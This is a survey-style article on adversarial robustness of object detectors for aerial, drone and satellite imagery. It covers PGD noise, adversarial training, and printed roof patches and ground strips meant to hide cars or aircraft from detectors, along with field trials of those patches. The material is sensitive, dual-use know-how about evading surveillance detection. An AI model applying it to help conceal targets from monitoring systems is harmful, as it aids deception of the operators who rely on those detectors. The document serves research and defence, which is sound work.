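# Adversarially robust object detection in aerial, drone and satellite imagery

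## Object detection from above and what an adversarial attack does to it

Object detection means finding every object of certain kinds in an image, marking where each one is and naming its kind. Overhead imagery is taken looking down from satellites, aircraft, drones and high fixed cameras. The objects in it are mostly vehicles, ships, aircraft and buildings, and the areas are too large for people to search by eye, so neural networks now do most of the detection. Like other neural networks for vision, they can make mistakes that a person would not when someone deliberately makes a small change to the image or to the scene in front of the camera. Researchers in adversarially robust detection try to build detectors that keep working under such changes, but the methods that help usually lower accuracy on ordinary images.

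*Object Detection in Aerial Images* (Ding, Xue and colleagues, 2021) lists civilian uses including urban management, precision agriculture, emergency rescue and disaster relief. For *Estimating the Impact of COVID-19 on Travel Demand in Houston Area* (2026), researchers trained a detector to count cars in satellite pictures. Armed forces and intelligence agencies are the other large group of users. *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues, 2020) describes how software can search military drone footage first, with a human operator then confirming or rejecting each detection. This can cut manual inspection by orders of magnitude, but the operator is never shown an aircraft that the software misses, so an opponent who wants to hide one has a reason to attack the software.

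### From an image to a list of boxes

A detector has two main parts, a backbone and a detection head. The backbone is a stack of network layers that turns pixels into features, which are grids of numbers that represent edges and textures and, deeper in the stack, larger shapes. *DMAT* (2025) notes that developers often start with a backbone already trained on a large dataset, usually for image classification. The detection head turns the features into boxes, classes and confidence scores. Many designs add a few layers between the two parts, called the neck, to combine features at different scales.

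Detectors differ in how the head predicts objects. *Designing Object Detection Models for TinyML* (2025) divides them into two-stage and one-stage detectors. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions likely to contain an object, then classify and refine each region. One-stage detectors such as YOLO predict classes and boxes in a single pass. They are generally faster and can be slightly less accurate. A newer family, beginning with DETR, uses a transformer to predict the whole set of objects directly.

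A one-stage or two-stage detector initially outputs far too many boxes to use, including many with tiny scores and several on each real object. A confidence threshold removes the low-scoring boxes. Non-maximum suppression then removes the duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats with the next remaining box. (DETR and its relatives do not need this step.) *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) set the confidence threshold at 0.5 for an overhead car detector, while *Beyond Classification* (2026), which compares detectors on microscope images, used 0.05. A low threshold suits measurement because it preserves nearly the whole ranking of boxes, but someone who has to act on the output will want a higher one to avoid false alarms.

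### Scoring a detector

Evaluators judge a detector's box by comparing it with the box a human annotator drew. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box around a car is 20 pixels long and 10 wide, and the detector's box is the same size but shifted 5 pixels along the car's length. The two share 15 × 10 = 150 square pixels and together cover 200 + 200 − 150 = 250, so the IoU is 0.6. This counts as a correct detection under the common threshold of 0.5.

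Average precision (AP) measures the whole ranked list for one class. Say an image holds four cars and the detector outputs five boxes:

| Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | no | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of real cars found so far. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Each car found adds a quarter to recall, so here AP = 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69. The fourth car, which the detector never found, adds nothing. Benchmarks differ a little in how they measure the area. Mean AP (mAP) is the average of AP over all classes, and AP50 is AP with the IoU requirement set at 0.5.

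### What is different from above

Scenes from the Chinese satellite Gaofen-2 in the dataset of Ding and colleagues usually measure about 29,200 by 27,620 pixels, which is too large for an ordinary graphics card to process at once. The team therefore cut each image into tiles of 1,024 pixels a side, starting a new tile every 824 pixels so that neighbours overlap. A scene of that size makes about 1,200 tiles. The detector runs on each tile separately, and the software then moves the boxes back to their places in the full scene and removes duplicates again.

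The objects in these huge scenes are small and often crowded. In the same dataset, 77% of objects are between 10 and 50 pixels high, against 43% in COCO, the standard collection of everyday photographs, and all the objects together fill under 2% of the image area. Xia, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *DOTA*, counted an average of 67 objects per image in an earlier version, compared with about seven in COCO. Orientation also varies more. Cars in street photographs stand on their wheels, but from above a car or ship can point in any direction, and an upright box around a diagonal ship includes a good deal of water and perhaps part of the next ship. Many overhead datasets therefore use oriented bounding boxes, which also specify an angle.

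Labels are scarce too. Lam, Kuzma and colleagues (2018) observe in *xView* that the vast majority of public satellite data is unlabeled, and most developers of overhead detectors start from models that others trained on everyday photographs. Even with a million labels, their baseline detector did worse on small cars, the second most numerous class, than on rarer but larger objects. Overhead detection therefore starts from lower accuracy, even before an attack.

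Seven public datasets recur in work on robust overhead detection. The counts below come from Ding and colleagues, except those for VisDrone, which come from *Detection and Tracking Meet Drones Challenge* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2020).

| Dataset | Images | Labelled objects | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOTA-v1.0 | 2,806 | 188,282 | 15 classes, several sources, oriented boxes |
| DOTA-v2.0 | 11,268 | 1,793,658 | 18 classes; adds very large scenes and many tiny objects |
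| DIOR | 23,463 | about 190,000 | 20 classes from Google Earth, upright boxes |
| xView | 1,413 | about 1 million | 60 classes from satellites, upright boxes |
| VisDrone | 10,209 stills, 263 video clips | over 2.5 million | 10 classes, including pedestrians and cars, from drones over 14 Chinese cities |
| HRSC2016 | 1,061 | 2,976 | ships, oriented boxes |
| UCAS-AOD | 1,510 | 14,596 | cars and aeroplanes, oriented boxes |
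| COWC | 53 | 32,716 | cars, each marked by a point at its centre |

Results on one of these datasets do not transfer directly to another, partly because the datasets differ in ground sample distance, the width on the ground that one pixel covers. It is 15 cm in COWC, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which made the dataset, and 30 cm in xView. In DIOR it ranges from half a metre to 30 metres, according to *Generalization-Enhanced Few-Shot Object Detection in Remote Sensing* (2025). A car 4.5 metres long is therefore 30 pixels long in COWC, 15 in xView and at most 9 in DIOR. The datasets were also built for different purposes. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and a Pentagon technology unit built xView for both national security and disaster response, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection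 Models* (2022).

### Adversarial perturbations and adversarial training

An adversarial perturbation is a change to a model's input intended to make the model err. In the most studied setting, the attacker may alter every pixel by up to a fixed amount, the perturbation budget ε. With ε = 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, a pixel of value 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128, a change people hardly notice. An adversarial patch covers only a small region, but the attacker may choose any colours there, so the patch is plainly visible and the attacker can print it.

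The standard attack within a budget is projected gradient descent (PGD). It uses the model's loss, L, the number that measures how wrong an output is and that ordinary training drives down. PGD drives it up. It works out for each pixel whether a higher or lower value would increase the loss, moves every pixel a small step that way, pulls any pixel that has left the budget back to its edge, and repeats:

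$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)$$

Here x^t is the image after t steps, y is the correct label, θ is the model's parameters, α is the step size, and Π projects the image back into the budget. The gradient ∇ depends on the parameters, so this is a white-box attack, which assumes full knowledge of the model.

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal for a classifier as a minimum over a maximum:

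$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the perturbation δ, with no pixel change above ε, that most increases the current model's loss. The outer minimum is the defender's problem of choosing parameters that keep the average loss over the data low under these perturbations. In practice, the developer runs PGD on each batch of training images and updates the model on the perturbed versions. Each update needs several extra passes through the network, one for every attack step. For a detector, the loss also has to cover the position of the boxes.

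Mądry and colleagues tested adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, with ε = 8 and seven attack steps per image. Their large network scored 95.2% on clean images after ordinary training. After adversarial training, it scored 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. They also found that training against a single-step attack at this ε gave no robustness to PGD, because the network overfitted to the narrow set of examples that attack produced. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes learned nothing and assigned every image to one class.

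Nine years of work have improved these figures without removing the trade-off. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 98 robust CIFAR-10 classifiers with ordinary models. The best robust model reaches 93.6% accuracy on clean images and 75.28% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks, still with ε = 8. The averages are 87.5% and 53.4%. On clean images, the robust models are on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate than ordinary models of the same or a closely related architecture. On ImageNet, whose photographs are larger and cover a thousand classes, robust models average 73.1% on clean images and 46.7% under attack, though with ε half as large, and their clean accuracy is 8.5 points below that of ordinary models. Classification is easier than detection, so these figures probably overestimate what a detector could achieve.

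### Four ways for a detector to fail

An attack can make a classifier fail only by outputting the wrong label, but it can make a detector fail in four ways. The detector can miss an object because the score of its box falls below the threshold, or report an object where there is none because the score at an empty spot rises above the threshold. It can also draw the right box but assign the wrong class, such as labeling a truck as a bus. Finally, it can misplace the box. In the worked example, a shift of 8 pixels instead of 5 lowers the IoU to 0.43, which turns a correct detection into an error even though the software still reports a car almost where the car is.

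AP combines missed objects, invented objects, wrong classes and misplaced boxes into one score. A missed object lowers recall and an invented one lowers precision. A wrong class or a misplaced box lowers both, because it leaves a real object unmatched and adds a false detection. A fall in mAP alone therefore doesn't show which error occurred, and the difference matters a lot to a user who can tolerate false alarms but not a missed aircraft.

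The effect of an attack also depends on the confidence threshold. Suppose an attack on the five-box example cuts the second car's score from 0.90 to 0.20. An evaluation with a threshold of 0.05 still counts that car but ranks it lower, and AP drops from 0.69 to 0.57. An operator whose screen shows only boxes above 0.5 now sees boxes for two of the four cars instead of three.

### The first attacks on overhead imagery

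In *Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* (2018), Czaja, Fendley and colleagues published what they believed to be the first study of adversarial examples for satellite images in visible light, and *Universal Adversarial Examples in Remote Sensing* (2022) also credits them as the first. They attacked a classifier that assigns a whole scene to a land-use class, such as hospital or crop field. They digitally placed an opaque square, 30 to 50 metres wide on the ground, over the centre of each scene and tried to make the classifier output a class they had chosen. The success rate was 11.9% for the smallest square, designed from a single picture of the site, and 53.1% for the largest, designed from four pictures taken on different dates. Attacks were more successful where the square covered more pixels. The attackers had full knowledge of the classifier, and a 50-metre panel would be conspicuous.

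Two years later Adhikari and colleagues, most at the Dutch research organisation TNO and some at the defence ministry, moved from scenes to objects. As far as they knew, nobody had made an adversarial attack to hide objects from a detector in aerial images. They optimised patches to hide aircraft from YOLOv2, a one-stage detector, on DOTA images. Because any patch hides part of the aircraft, they used patches of random noise in the same size as a control. With a patch one-fifth as wide and high as the aircraft's box, AP fell to 5.6%, against 52.3% for noise. With a patch one-tenth as wide and high, which covers 1% of the box, it fell to 37.8%, against 94.0% for noise. The smaller patch shows the effect of the adversarial pattern more clearly, since covering so little of an aircraft does almost no harm by itself. In one example picture, jets with adversarial patches mostly scored between 0.01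 and 0.04, far below the threshold of 0.4. A patch beside the aircraft was much less effective, lowering AP from 99.0% to 83.3%.

These percentages overstate the detector's starting accuracy, because the team treated its detections on unaltered images as the correct answers, which sets clean AP at 100%. The team also tested the patches only on the detector they had been optimised against. Both early studies were purely digital. Du and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that neither team had printed its patches and photographed them from the air.

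## What an attacker can change in an overhead image

Someone who wants to hide an aircraft from a satellite must either tamper with the image data between the camera and the detector or change something on the ground before the satellite passes. In *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection*, Mei, Lian and colleagues (2023) distinguish digital attacks, which alter pixel values after the camera has recorded them, from physical attacks, which alter the target or the imaging process.

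Researchers use a threat model to specify what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Du and colleagues assume an attacker who wants to hide the cars in one chosen place, knows everything about the detector, and can print patches and lay them out at the site. An attacker has this full knowledge whenever the operator uses a known open-source detector, and assuming it also shows the defender the most damage an attack could do.

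### Noise over the whole image

To add PGD noise, an attacker must be able to change every pixel and, in the standard form of the attack, must know the detector's parameters. The attacker can then choose how the detector fails. On ground-level photographs, *TOG* (2020) demonstrated separate attacks that make a detector miss objects, report objects that aren't there, or assign the wrong class.

An attacker might be able to tamper with a satellite image at several points before it reaches a detector. *Securing Satellite Link Segment* (2024) identifies a possible compromise at each step, from the uploaded schedule through acquisition and on-board storage to delivery at the ground station. Operators also increasingly rent shared ground stations and relay data through equipment from several vendors, which *Satellite Intelligence* (2026) describes as a larger attack surface than the older point-to-point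 links. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning Threats to Spacecraft* (2024), an intruder in the ground systems could also learn about the model. *Rethinking Satellite Cybersecurity* (2023) finds that existing space standards give little guidance on detecting adversarial inputs. These papers describe possible weak points and are not evidence that anyone has put adversarial noise into a satellite feed.

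The system in *A Generic On-Board AI Processing Chain for Earth Observation* (2026) runs the detector on the satellite and sends down masks or detections instead of full scenes, so an attacker on the radio link cannot alter the detector's input. That attacker could still try to delete a detection from the message, which requires no adversarial noise.

An attacker can also interfere with the camera. In *Understanding Impacts of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Object Detection*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) studied electromagnetic signals that disturb an image sensor, leaving the picture noisy or incomplete and causing detection errors. This gives the attacker much coarser control than setting each pixel, and it seems more plausible against a camera on a mast than against one in orbit.

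### A patch on the object

An attacker with a printed patch needs access to the vehicle or aircraft but not to anyone's computers. The attacker usually wants the detector to miss the object. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026), for example, assumes a driver who wants to hide a car from a traffic camera and can put one printed patch on its roof. It considers two such attackers. One has a public model of the same kind as the detector and some training pictures but does not know about the defence. The other has the defended detector's parameters and designs the patch against them.

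In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Gavin Hartnett and colleagues used patches that produce false detections on their own surface and suppress real ones nearby. They note that fixing one to a car would replace one detection with several. Such a patch makes more sense as a decoy on the ground than as a way to hide the car it is fixed to.

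*Threatening Patch Attacks on Object Detection in Optical Remote Sensing Images* (2023) uses "patch" more loosely, to mean faint noise confined to selected regions of an image. An attacker can add this noise only by editing the image file, which requires the same access as adding noise to the whole image. Defence papers sometimes blur the distinction between physical and digital patches too. *Minority Reports Defense* (2020) cites stickers on road signs as its motivation but lets the attacker set every pixel in a square to any value, without accounting for how printing and photographing a sticker would change those values.

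### A pattern beside the object

Du and colleagues also designed three strips, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, that lie on the ground around a car. The attacker needs control of the parking space but does not have to modify the car, which can drive straight into the pattern. The strips are still meant to make the detector miss the car, and they stop protecting it when it leaves. The attacker needs the same knowledge as for a roof patch. The attack works only if the detector responds to pixels outside the object, and in digital tests by Adhikari's team, a patch beside an aircraft was far less effective than one on top of it.

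### One pattern for many images

An attacker computes a universal pattern once and uses it on many images. The pattern may be faint noise or a visible patch. *Resilience of Autonomous Vehicle Object Category Detection to Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) uses an algorithm that works through a set of training images and adjusts a single faint pattern until the detector finds nothing in most of them. The attacker needs sample images and a model, but not the image under attack.

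Some unusual attacks add a pattern to the image without changing the scene. Sadi, Talukder and colleagues (2021), in *Attacking Deep Learning AI Hardware with Universal Adversarial Perturbation*, simulated malicious code that adds stored noise inside the chip running the network, after any check on the incoming image. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, put a mostly translucent sticker over a lens, so that every photograph carried the same pattern. The sticker made image classifiers output a chosen wrong class 49.6% of the time. An attacker could put a sticker on a drone's camera before take-off or on a camera on a pole, but could hardly reach one on a satellite.

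A printed patch also has to work across many pictures, at least those of one site, because the attacker cannot redesign it for each frame. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) measured how much this requirement weakens a patch in simulated drone images. They attacked a segmentation network, which labels each pixel instead of drawing boxes. On 24 test frames, a 2-metre roof patch tailored to each frame removed 47% of the vehicle pixels outside the patch, while a patch that had to work for all vehicles and heights removed 6.5%. Demonstrations that tailor the patch to a single picture can therefore greatly overstate how well a printed one would work.

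### How many pixels the attacker gets

The width of a patch in pixels is its width on the ground divided by the ground sample distance. At 0.3 metres per pixel, a patch one metre square is about 3 pixels wide. At 0.05 metres per pixel, it is 20 pixels wide. The table gives the sizes in pixels, calculated the same way, of the patches of Du and colleagues and of a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide.

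| Item | 0.3 m per pixel | 0.15 m per pixel | 0.05 m per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, 1 m square | 3 × 3 | 7 × 7 | 20 × 20 |
| Roof patch, 1.19 × 0.84 m | 4 × 3 | 8 × 6 | 24 × 17 |
| Ground strip, 3.2 × 0.2 m | 11 × 0.7 | 21 × 1.3 | 64 × 4 |
| Car | 15 × 6 | 30 × 12 | 90 × 36 |

The square patch covers about 400 pixels in the drone image but only about 11 in the satellite image, which leaves little room for a pattern. The ground strip is narrower than one satellite pixel, so its colours mix with the asphalt on either side. To cover 20 by 20 pixels in the satellite image, a patch would have to be 6 metres square, which is larger than the car. Hiding an aircraft is easier because there is room for a larger patch. An airliner with a 36-metre wingspan is 120 pixels across at 0.3 metres per pixel, so a patch a fifth as wide would span 24 pixels.

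Digital experiments can hide this problem. Hartnett and colleagues point out that their 160-pixel patch, designed on xView images, would cover a square 48 metres wide on the ground. The printed version was about 1.2 metres wide, roughly a fortieth of that width.

Drone images can be coarse, because ground sample distance grows with height. Shrestha and colleagues simulated a camera with optics close to those of a common DJI drone and an image 1,280 pixels wide. Its resolution is 0.05 metres per pixel from about 36 metres up and 0.3 metres per pixel from 213 metres, the same as xView's satellite images. A sharper camera would reach the same resolutions from higher up, but the patch would still cover fewer pixels as the drone climbs.

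### What happens to a printed pattern

A pattern loses colour, contrast and detail between the printer and the detector. Shrestha and colleagues printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it and found the reproduced colours about 46% less saturated on average than those requested. This loss need not weaken a patch much. A patch they designed within the measured colour range from the start was stronger than an unrestricted-colour version on three of six ordinary segmentation models and slightly weaker on two of four detectors.

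Blur is harder to overcome. One 2-metre patch had 256 cells along each side, so at 0.056 metres per pixel, each pixel is more than seven cells wide. The sensor records roughly the average of those cells, and texture finer than a pixel disappears. Attackers therefore favour smooth patterns with broad areas of colour.

Haze lowers the contrast between those areas, and the sun's height changes their brightness and can throw shadows across them. Vegetation and weather may also change in the days before a satellite returns, as Czaja and colleagues stress. An oblique view shortens a flat patch in one direction, by half at 60 degrees from vertical. In simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, attacks on one segmentation model succeeded 28.9% of the time within 10 degrees of vertical and never beyond 60 degrees. From nearly overhead, success fell from 69.1% below 30 metres to 3.6% above 50 metres.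 Success varied less with the time of day, between 10.8% and 17.4%. The four detectors showed no clear trend with angle because the patches barely affected them from any direction, only slightly more than an ordinary decal of the same size.

Software then resamples the image to the size the detector expects and often compresses it. In one digital example, Hartnett and colleagues shrank either the patch or the image to 89.5% of its size, and the attack stopped working. Training a patch on randomly resized images did not fix the problem in their tests. Compression discards fine detail, which affects both faint noise and printed texture. *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) therefore replaces pixel-by-pixel noise with soft, fog-like shapes, which survived JPEG compression and filtering in attacks on scene classifiers. The shapes look natural, but they are still edits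 to the file, because an attacker cannot control the shape of real fog.

### Is whole-image noise the right test?

In 2018, Czaja and colleagues raised the main objection to subtle changes across an entire scene, calling them implausible because one image from the IKONOS satellite can span 11.3 kilometres. They were discussing changes made on the ground, and there they are surely right, since ε = 8 would mean shifting the colour of all that countryside by 3%. Their argument does not cover an attacker who can alter the image file.

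Hartnett and colleagues doubt that an intruder in the defender's network would bother with adversarial noise when far more destructive actions are available. In a footnote, they allow one exception, where one service collects the images, another processes them, and the attacker alters the images in transit.

An intruder who deletes image files will be noticed, whereas one who makes the detector miss an aircraft may not be. But someone who can rewrite the image could also copy empty tarmac over the aircraft, which would deceive human analysts as well as the software and requires no knowledge of the detector. Adversarial noise becomes attractive only in narrower cases, such as when the attacker can reach the detector's input but not its output and can't edit scenes individually. The attacker could then add a universal pattern to every image automatically. Even then, a digital signature applied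 on the satellite and checked just before detection would expose changes made in transit. This is simpler than retraining the detector and doesn't reduce accuracy on unaltered images, but it wouldn't help if the attacker had compromised the camera or the processor.

Another argument for whole-image noise does not depend on realism. Chen and Chu (2024), in *On the adversarial robustness of aerial detection*, note that digital attacks run under ideal conditions, without the uncontrolled light and cloud that complicate physical trials, so researchers can use them to probe a model's weaknesses. Noise within a budget is also a demanding test, because the attacker may choose the worst combination of changes anywhere in the image. A detector that withstood every such combination would withstand any milder disturbance within the same limits.

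A printed patch can exceed the limits set for whole-image noise. On a tile of 1,024 pixels a side, whole-image noise with ε = 8 can change about 3.1 million colour values, each by at most 8. A patch of 3 by 3 pixels changes only 27 values, but can raise one from 120 to 255. Neither set of changes contains the other, so a "worst-case" result applies only to the kind of change tested. Robustness to noise might carry over to patches, but confirming that takes a separate experiment.

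Wang and colleagues expect training on pixel noise to help little against patches. They argue that it protects only against "unrealistic" changes to irrelevant features such as the background, and can reduce clean accuracy by up to 20%. Their claim draws on a theory that separates task-relevant features from irrelevant ones, and their own case study covers only car detection with fewer than 1,000 training images. This is a good reason to test patches directly, but it is not enough to rule out any benefit from noise training.

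The main training studies on aerial and satellite datasets use whole-image noise, even though the papers concede that real attacks would probably be patches. This mismatch is serious for a low-flying drone that runs its own detector, because a roof patch can fill hundreds of pixels and the image doesn't pass through a long data chain where someone could tamper with it. The mismatch matters less for satellite images of cars, where a patch that fits on the roof covers about a dozen pixels and the file may pass through several companies before it reaches the detector.

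## Field trials with printed patches

*CBA* (2023), which places patterns in the background instead of on the target, notes that physical attacks on aerial detectors are scarce. The few teams that have photographed printed patterns from above report conflicting results. Du and colleagues sharply lowered a detector's scores for parked and moving cars, but Hartnett's team filmed a Jeep in 22 drone sequences and found no frame in which a patch worked as intended.

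### A side street and a car park

Du and colleagues filmed a side street from a tenth floor, 40 metres up, and a car park with about 400 spaces from a drone at 60 metres. They used a YOLOv3 detector trained on COWC, where it reached an AP50 of 0.50. They first photographed both places and optimised a separate roof patch for each on several hundred of the photographs. They made ground strips only for the side street, because the cars in the car park stood too close together. Each printed roof patch was the size of an A0 sheet.

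The team then filmed a grey, a white and a blue car with and without the patterns. For each car, they divided YOLOv3's average objectness score with the pattern by its average score without it. The objectness score is the model's estimate of how likely a box is to contain an object. A ratio of 0.25 means that the average score fell by three quarters.

| Place and pattern | Conditions | Grey car | White car | Blue car |
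|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side street, roof patch | parked, sun | 0.251 | 0.285 | – |
| Side street, roof patch | parked, shade | 0.255 | 0.197 | – |
| Side street, roof patch | moving, sun and shade | 0.343 | 0.286 | – |
| Side street, ground strips | parked, sun | 0.429 | 0.748 | – |
| Car park, roof patch | parked, sun | 0.509 | 0.746 | – |
| Car park, roof patch | parked, shade | – | – | 0.208 |

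If a car scores 0.9 without a patch, its score would fall to 0.18 at the lowest ratio in the table and to 0.67 at the highest. At the team's threshold of 0.5, a patch with the lowest ratio would usually hide the car, but one with the highest usually would not. The paper's text reports that scores fell by 25% to 85%, but the ratios correspond to falls of 25% to 80%.

The patch on the grey car worked almost equally well in sun and shade, and the patch on the white car worked somewhat better in shade. The car-park trial adds little evidence about shade, because the only shaded car was the blue one, which had a lower score even without a patch. The team did not film in rain, fog or snow, but added them to photographs with software. This simulated weather cut the average fall in scores from 71% to 62% for the side-street roof patch and from 88% to 77% for the car-park patch. Optimising the patches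 on images with simulated weather made them weaker, even in simulated weather.

The digital tests were a poor guide to which pattern would work best outdoors. The strips lowered scores more than the roof patch in digital tests (81% against 71%), but they did worse in the street. The car-park patch was the stronger of the two roof patches digitally, but outdoors it affected the grey and white cars much less than the side-street patch did. The drone's greater height may be the reason, although the scene, the camera and the patch also differed.

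Some of the effect may come simply from covering the roof. In the digital tests, a roof patch of random colours lowered scores by 29% in the side street and 51% in the car park. The team did not film a random patch outdoors, so the field results do not show how much of the effect came from the adversarial pattern.

### The same trial counted twice

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, ran new digital tests on the side-street images. The detector's mAP fell from 56.2% to 6.0% with a roof patch and to 7.5% with three ground strips, compared with 20.0% and 27.3% for random patterns in the same positions. Their table of physical results cites Du and colleagues, and all eleven ratios and the total numbers of frames are identical to those from the earlier trial, so the field evidence is the same. Shrestha and colleagues, however,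 count Woo and Lee as one of two independent studies that agree with their own negative result.

Woo and Lee suggest that strips do worse outdoors because they depend on their exact position around the car, whereas a roof patch moves with the car. This is plausible, but they did not test it. They also conclude that training patches on simulated weather does not help the attacker. That is true of objectness scores, but weather-trained patches lowered mAP further than patches trained without weather in every comparison, for example to 4.1% instead of 6.0% for the roof patch.

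### A Jeep in the desert

For *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, researchers from the RAND Corporation and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology drove a Jeep Wrangler around a property in the Californian desert. A drone followed it, mostly at 400 feet (122 metres), and recorded nearly all the video at 1,920 by 1,080 pixels.

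The researchers used four versions of Faster R-CNN. One was trained only on COCO's everyday photographs, and the others were trained further on xView, COWC or drone pictures of a Humvee in the desert. Some performed poorly before any attack. The xView model's mAP, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, was 0.05, compared with about 0.22 for the baseline that the dataset's makers had released. The COCO-only model scored 0.00 on cars viewed from above.

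In digital tests, a patch 160 pixels wide cut the COWC model's mAP from 0.45 to 0.19 and the Humvee model's from 0.71 to 0.14, while random patches of that size left them at 0.40 and 0.71. The team then printed patches on sheets up to 4 feet (1.2 metres) square, fixed some to the Jeep and laid others along its route. The patches were meant to make the detector report false objects on the patch and miss real ones nearby, but the team found no frame in which this happened. In two of the example frames, the xView model still found the Jeep and labelled it a truck or haul truck.

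Hartnett and colleagues checked whether a printing error had caused the patches to fail. The detector reported many false objects in close-up phone photographs of the printed patches, but none in a photograph of a white wall. The patches also worked when the team pasted them digitally into the desert footage, so printing alone had not ruined them. The team suspects that the change in size caused the failure, since the patches were very sensitive to rescaling.

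The RAND report *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, describes what appears to be the same trial but gives a different result. From about 100 feet (30 metres), the patches caused two models to draw separate boxes on parts of the Jeep instead of one around it. Above that height, the effect disappeared because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. The two accounts may be compatible, since the patches were not meant to split the box. But both illustrate the outcome with example frames and give no error rate for each height, so it is hard to know how often the patches had any effect.

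The attack was also far from the best possible. The team tried only one method and trained only one patch to handle changes in size. It did not optimise the printed patches on pictures of the desert site, whereas Du's team had prepared its patches for the place where it would use them.

### Measured inks and model vehicles

Limiting a patch to printable colours had sometimes made it stronger. Shrestha and colleagues first suspected that this was because duller colours produce smoother patterns, which survive blur better, but eleven further patches did not support this explanation.

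The team tested the effect of colour on only one segmentation model. More saturated colours left the success rate almost unchanged, at 14% to 15%, and varying the number of colours from 3 to 32 showed no trend. But three random sets of eight colours, matched for lightness and saturation and differing in hue, gave success rates from 3.5% to 13.6%. The particular hues seem to matter, and the team does not know why.

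The physical test used printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles. A model photographed from a proportionally shorter distance fills as many pixels as a real vehicle seen from the air. Each model was photographed with and without the decal, and 21 of the 24 pairs of photographs matched heights covered by the simulation, from about 21 to 49 metres. The detector, RetinaNet, found the vehicle in both photographs of all 21 pairs.

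No successes in 21 attempts does not mean a success rate of zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of 21 failures in a row is (1 − p)²¹, which falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/21} \approx 0.133$$

The team can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, a success rate above 13.3%. They can't rule out 12.1%, the rate in their simulation when viewed from nearly overhead. They estimate that distinguishing 12.1% from zero would take about 100 pairs.

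Even this bound treats the 21 pairs as independent, although they came from only seven camera poses. If photographs from the same pose always had the same outcome, the sample would amount to seven attempts and the bound would rise to 35%. The only success, which lowered the vehicle's score from 0.570 to 0.356, came from an equivalent height below 19 metres. The team excluded this result from the bound because the simulation did not go that low. They also warn against applying the bound to full-size vehicles outdoors.

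### A car wrapped in film

Di, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, covered the bodywork of a full-size Peugeot 307 in printed matte film. They took 394 photographs of it with and without the film, from the ground and from a rooftop about two storeys up, and ran six detectors trained on COCO. YOLOv5 missed 3.9% of the cars without the film and 17.0% with it. YOLO11, a newer YOLO model, missed 4.4% without the film and 7.4% with it. Faster R-CNN missed fewer cars with the film than without it, perhaps because they took the two sets of photographs a week apart.

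The effect was much smaller than in simulation, where YOLOv5's miss rate rose from 28.8% to 59.5%. The team had optimised the pattern against YOLOv3 for a different car, then stretched and enlarged it to fit the Peugeot. Low light weakened the effect further, and YOLOv5 missed 7.6% of the wrapped cars in photographs taken from late afternoon to twilight.

Only 26 of the pictures came from a drone. In examples from these, detectors labelled the car a snowboard, a bottle or a mobile phone, and Di and colleagues conclude that the camouflage is especially effective from above. The examples are weak evidence for this, because the researchers give no error rates for the drone pictures and don't compare them with pictures of the unwrapped car from the same angle. Detectors trained on everyday photographs often fail on overhead cars anyway, as the COCO-only model in the desert study did.

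### Why the trials disagree

| Trial | Camera height | Detector | Pattern | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | 40 and 60 m | YOLOv3 trained on COWC | roof patch or ground strips, made for the site | score with pattern divided by score without | 0.20 to 0.75 |
| Hartnett and colleagues | mostly 122 m | four versions of Faster R-CNN | patches up to 1.2 m square, made on other datasets | false objects on the patch, missed objects nearby | no successful frame |
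| Shrestha and colleagues | equivalent to 21–49 m | RetinaNet trained on simulated images | decal for many vehicles and heights | vehicle missed | 0 of 21 |
| Di and colleagues | ground to two storeys | six detectors trained on COCO | film over the bodywork | share of cars missed | from 3 points lower to 13 points higher |

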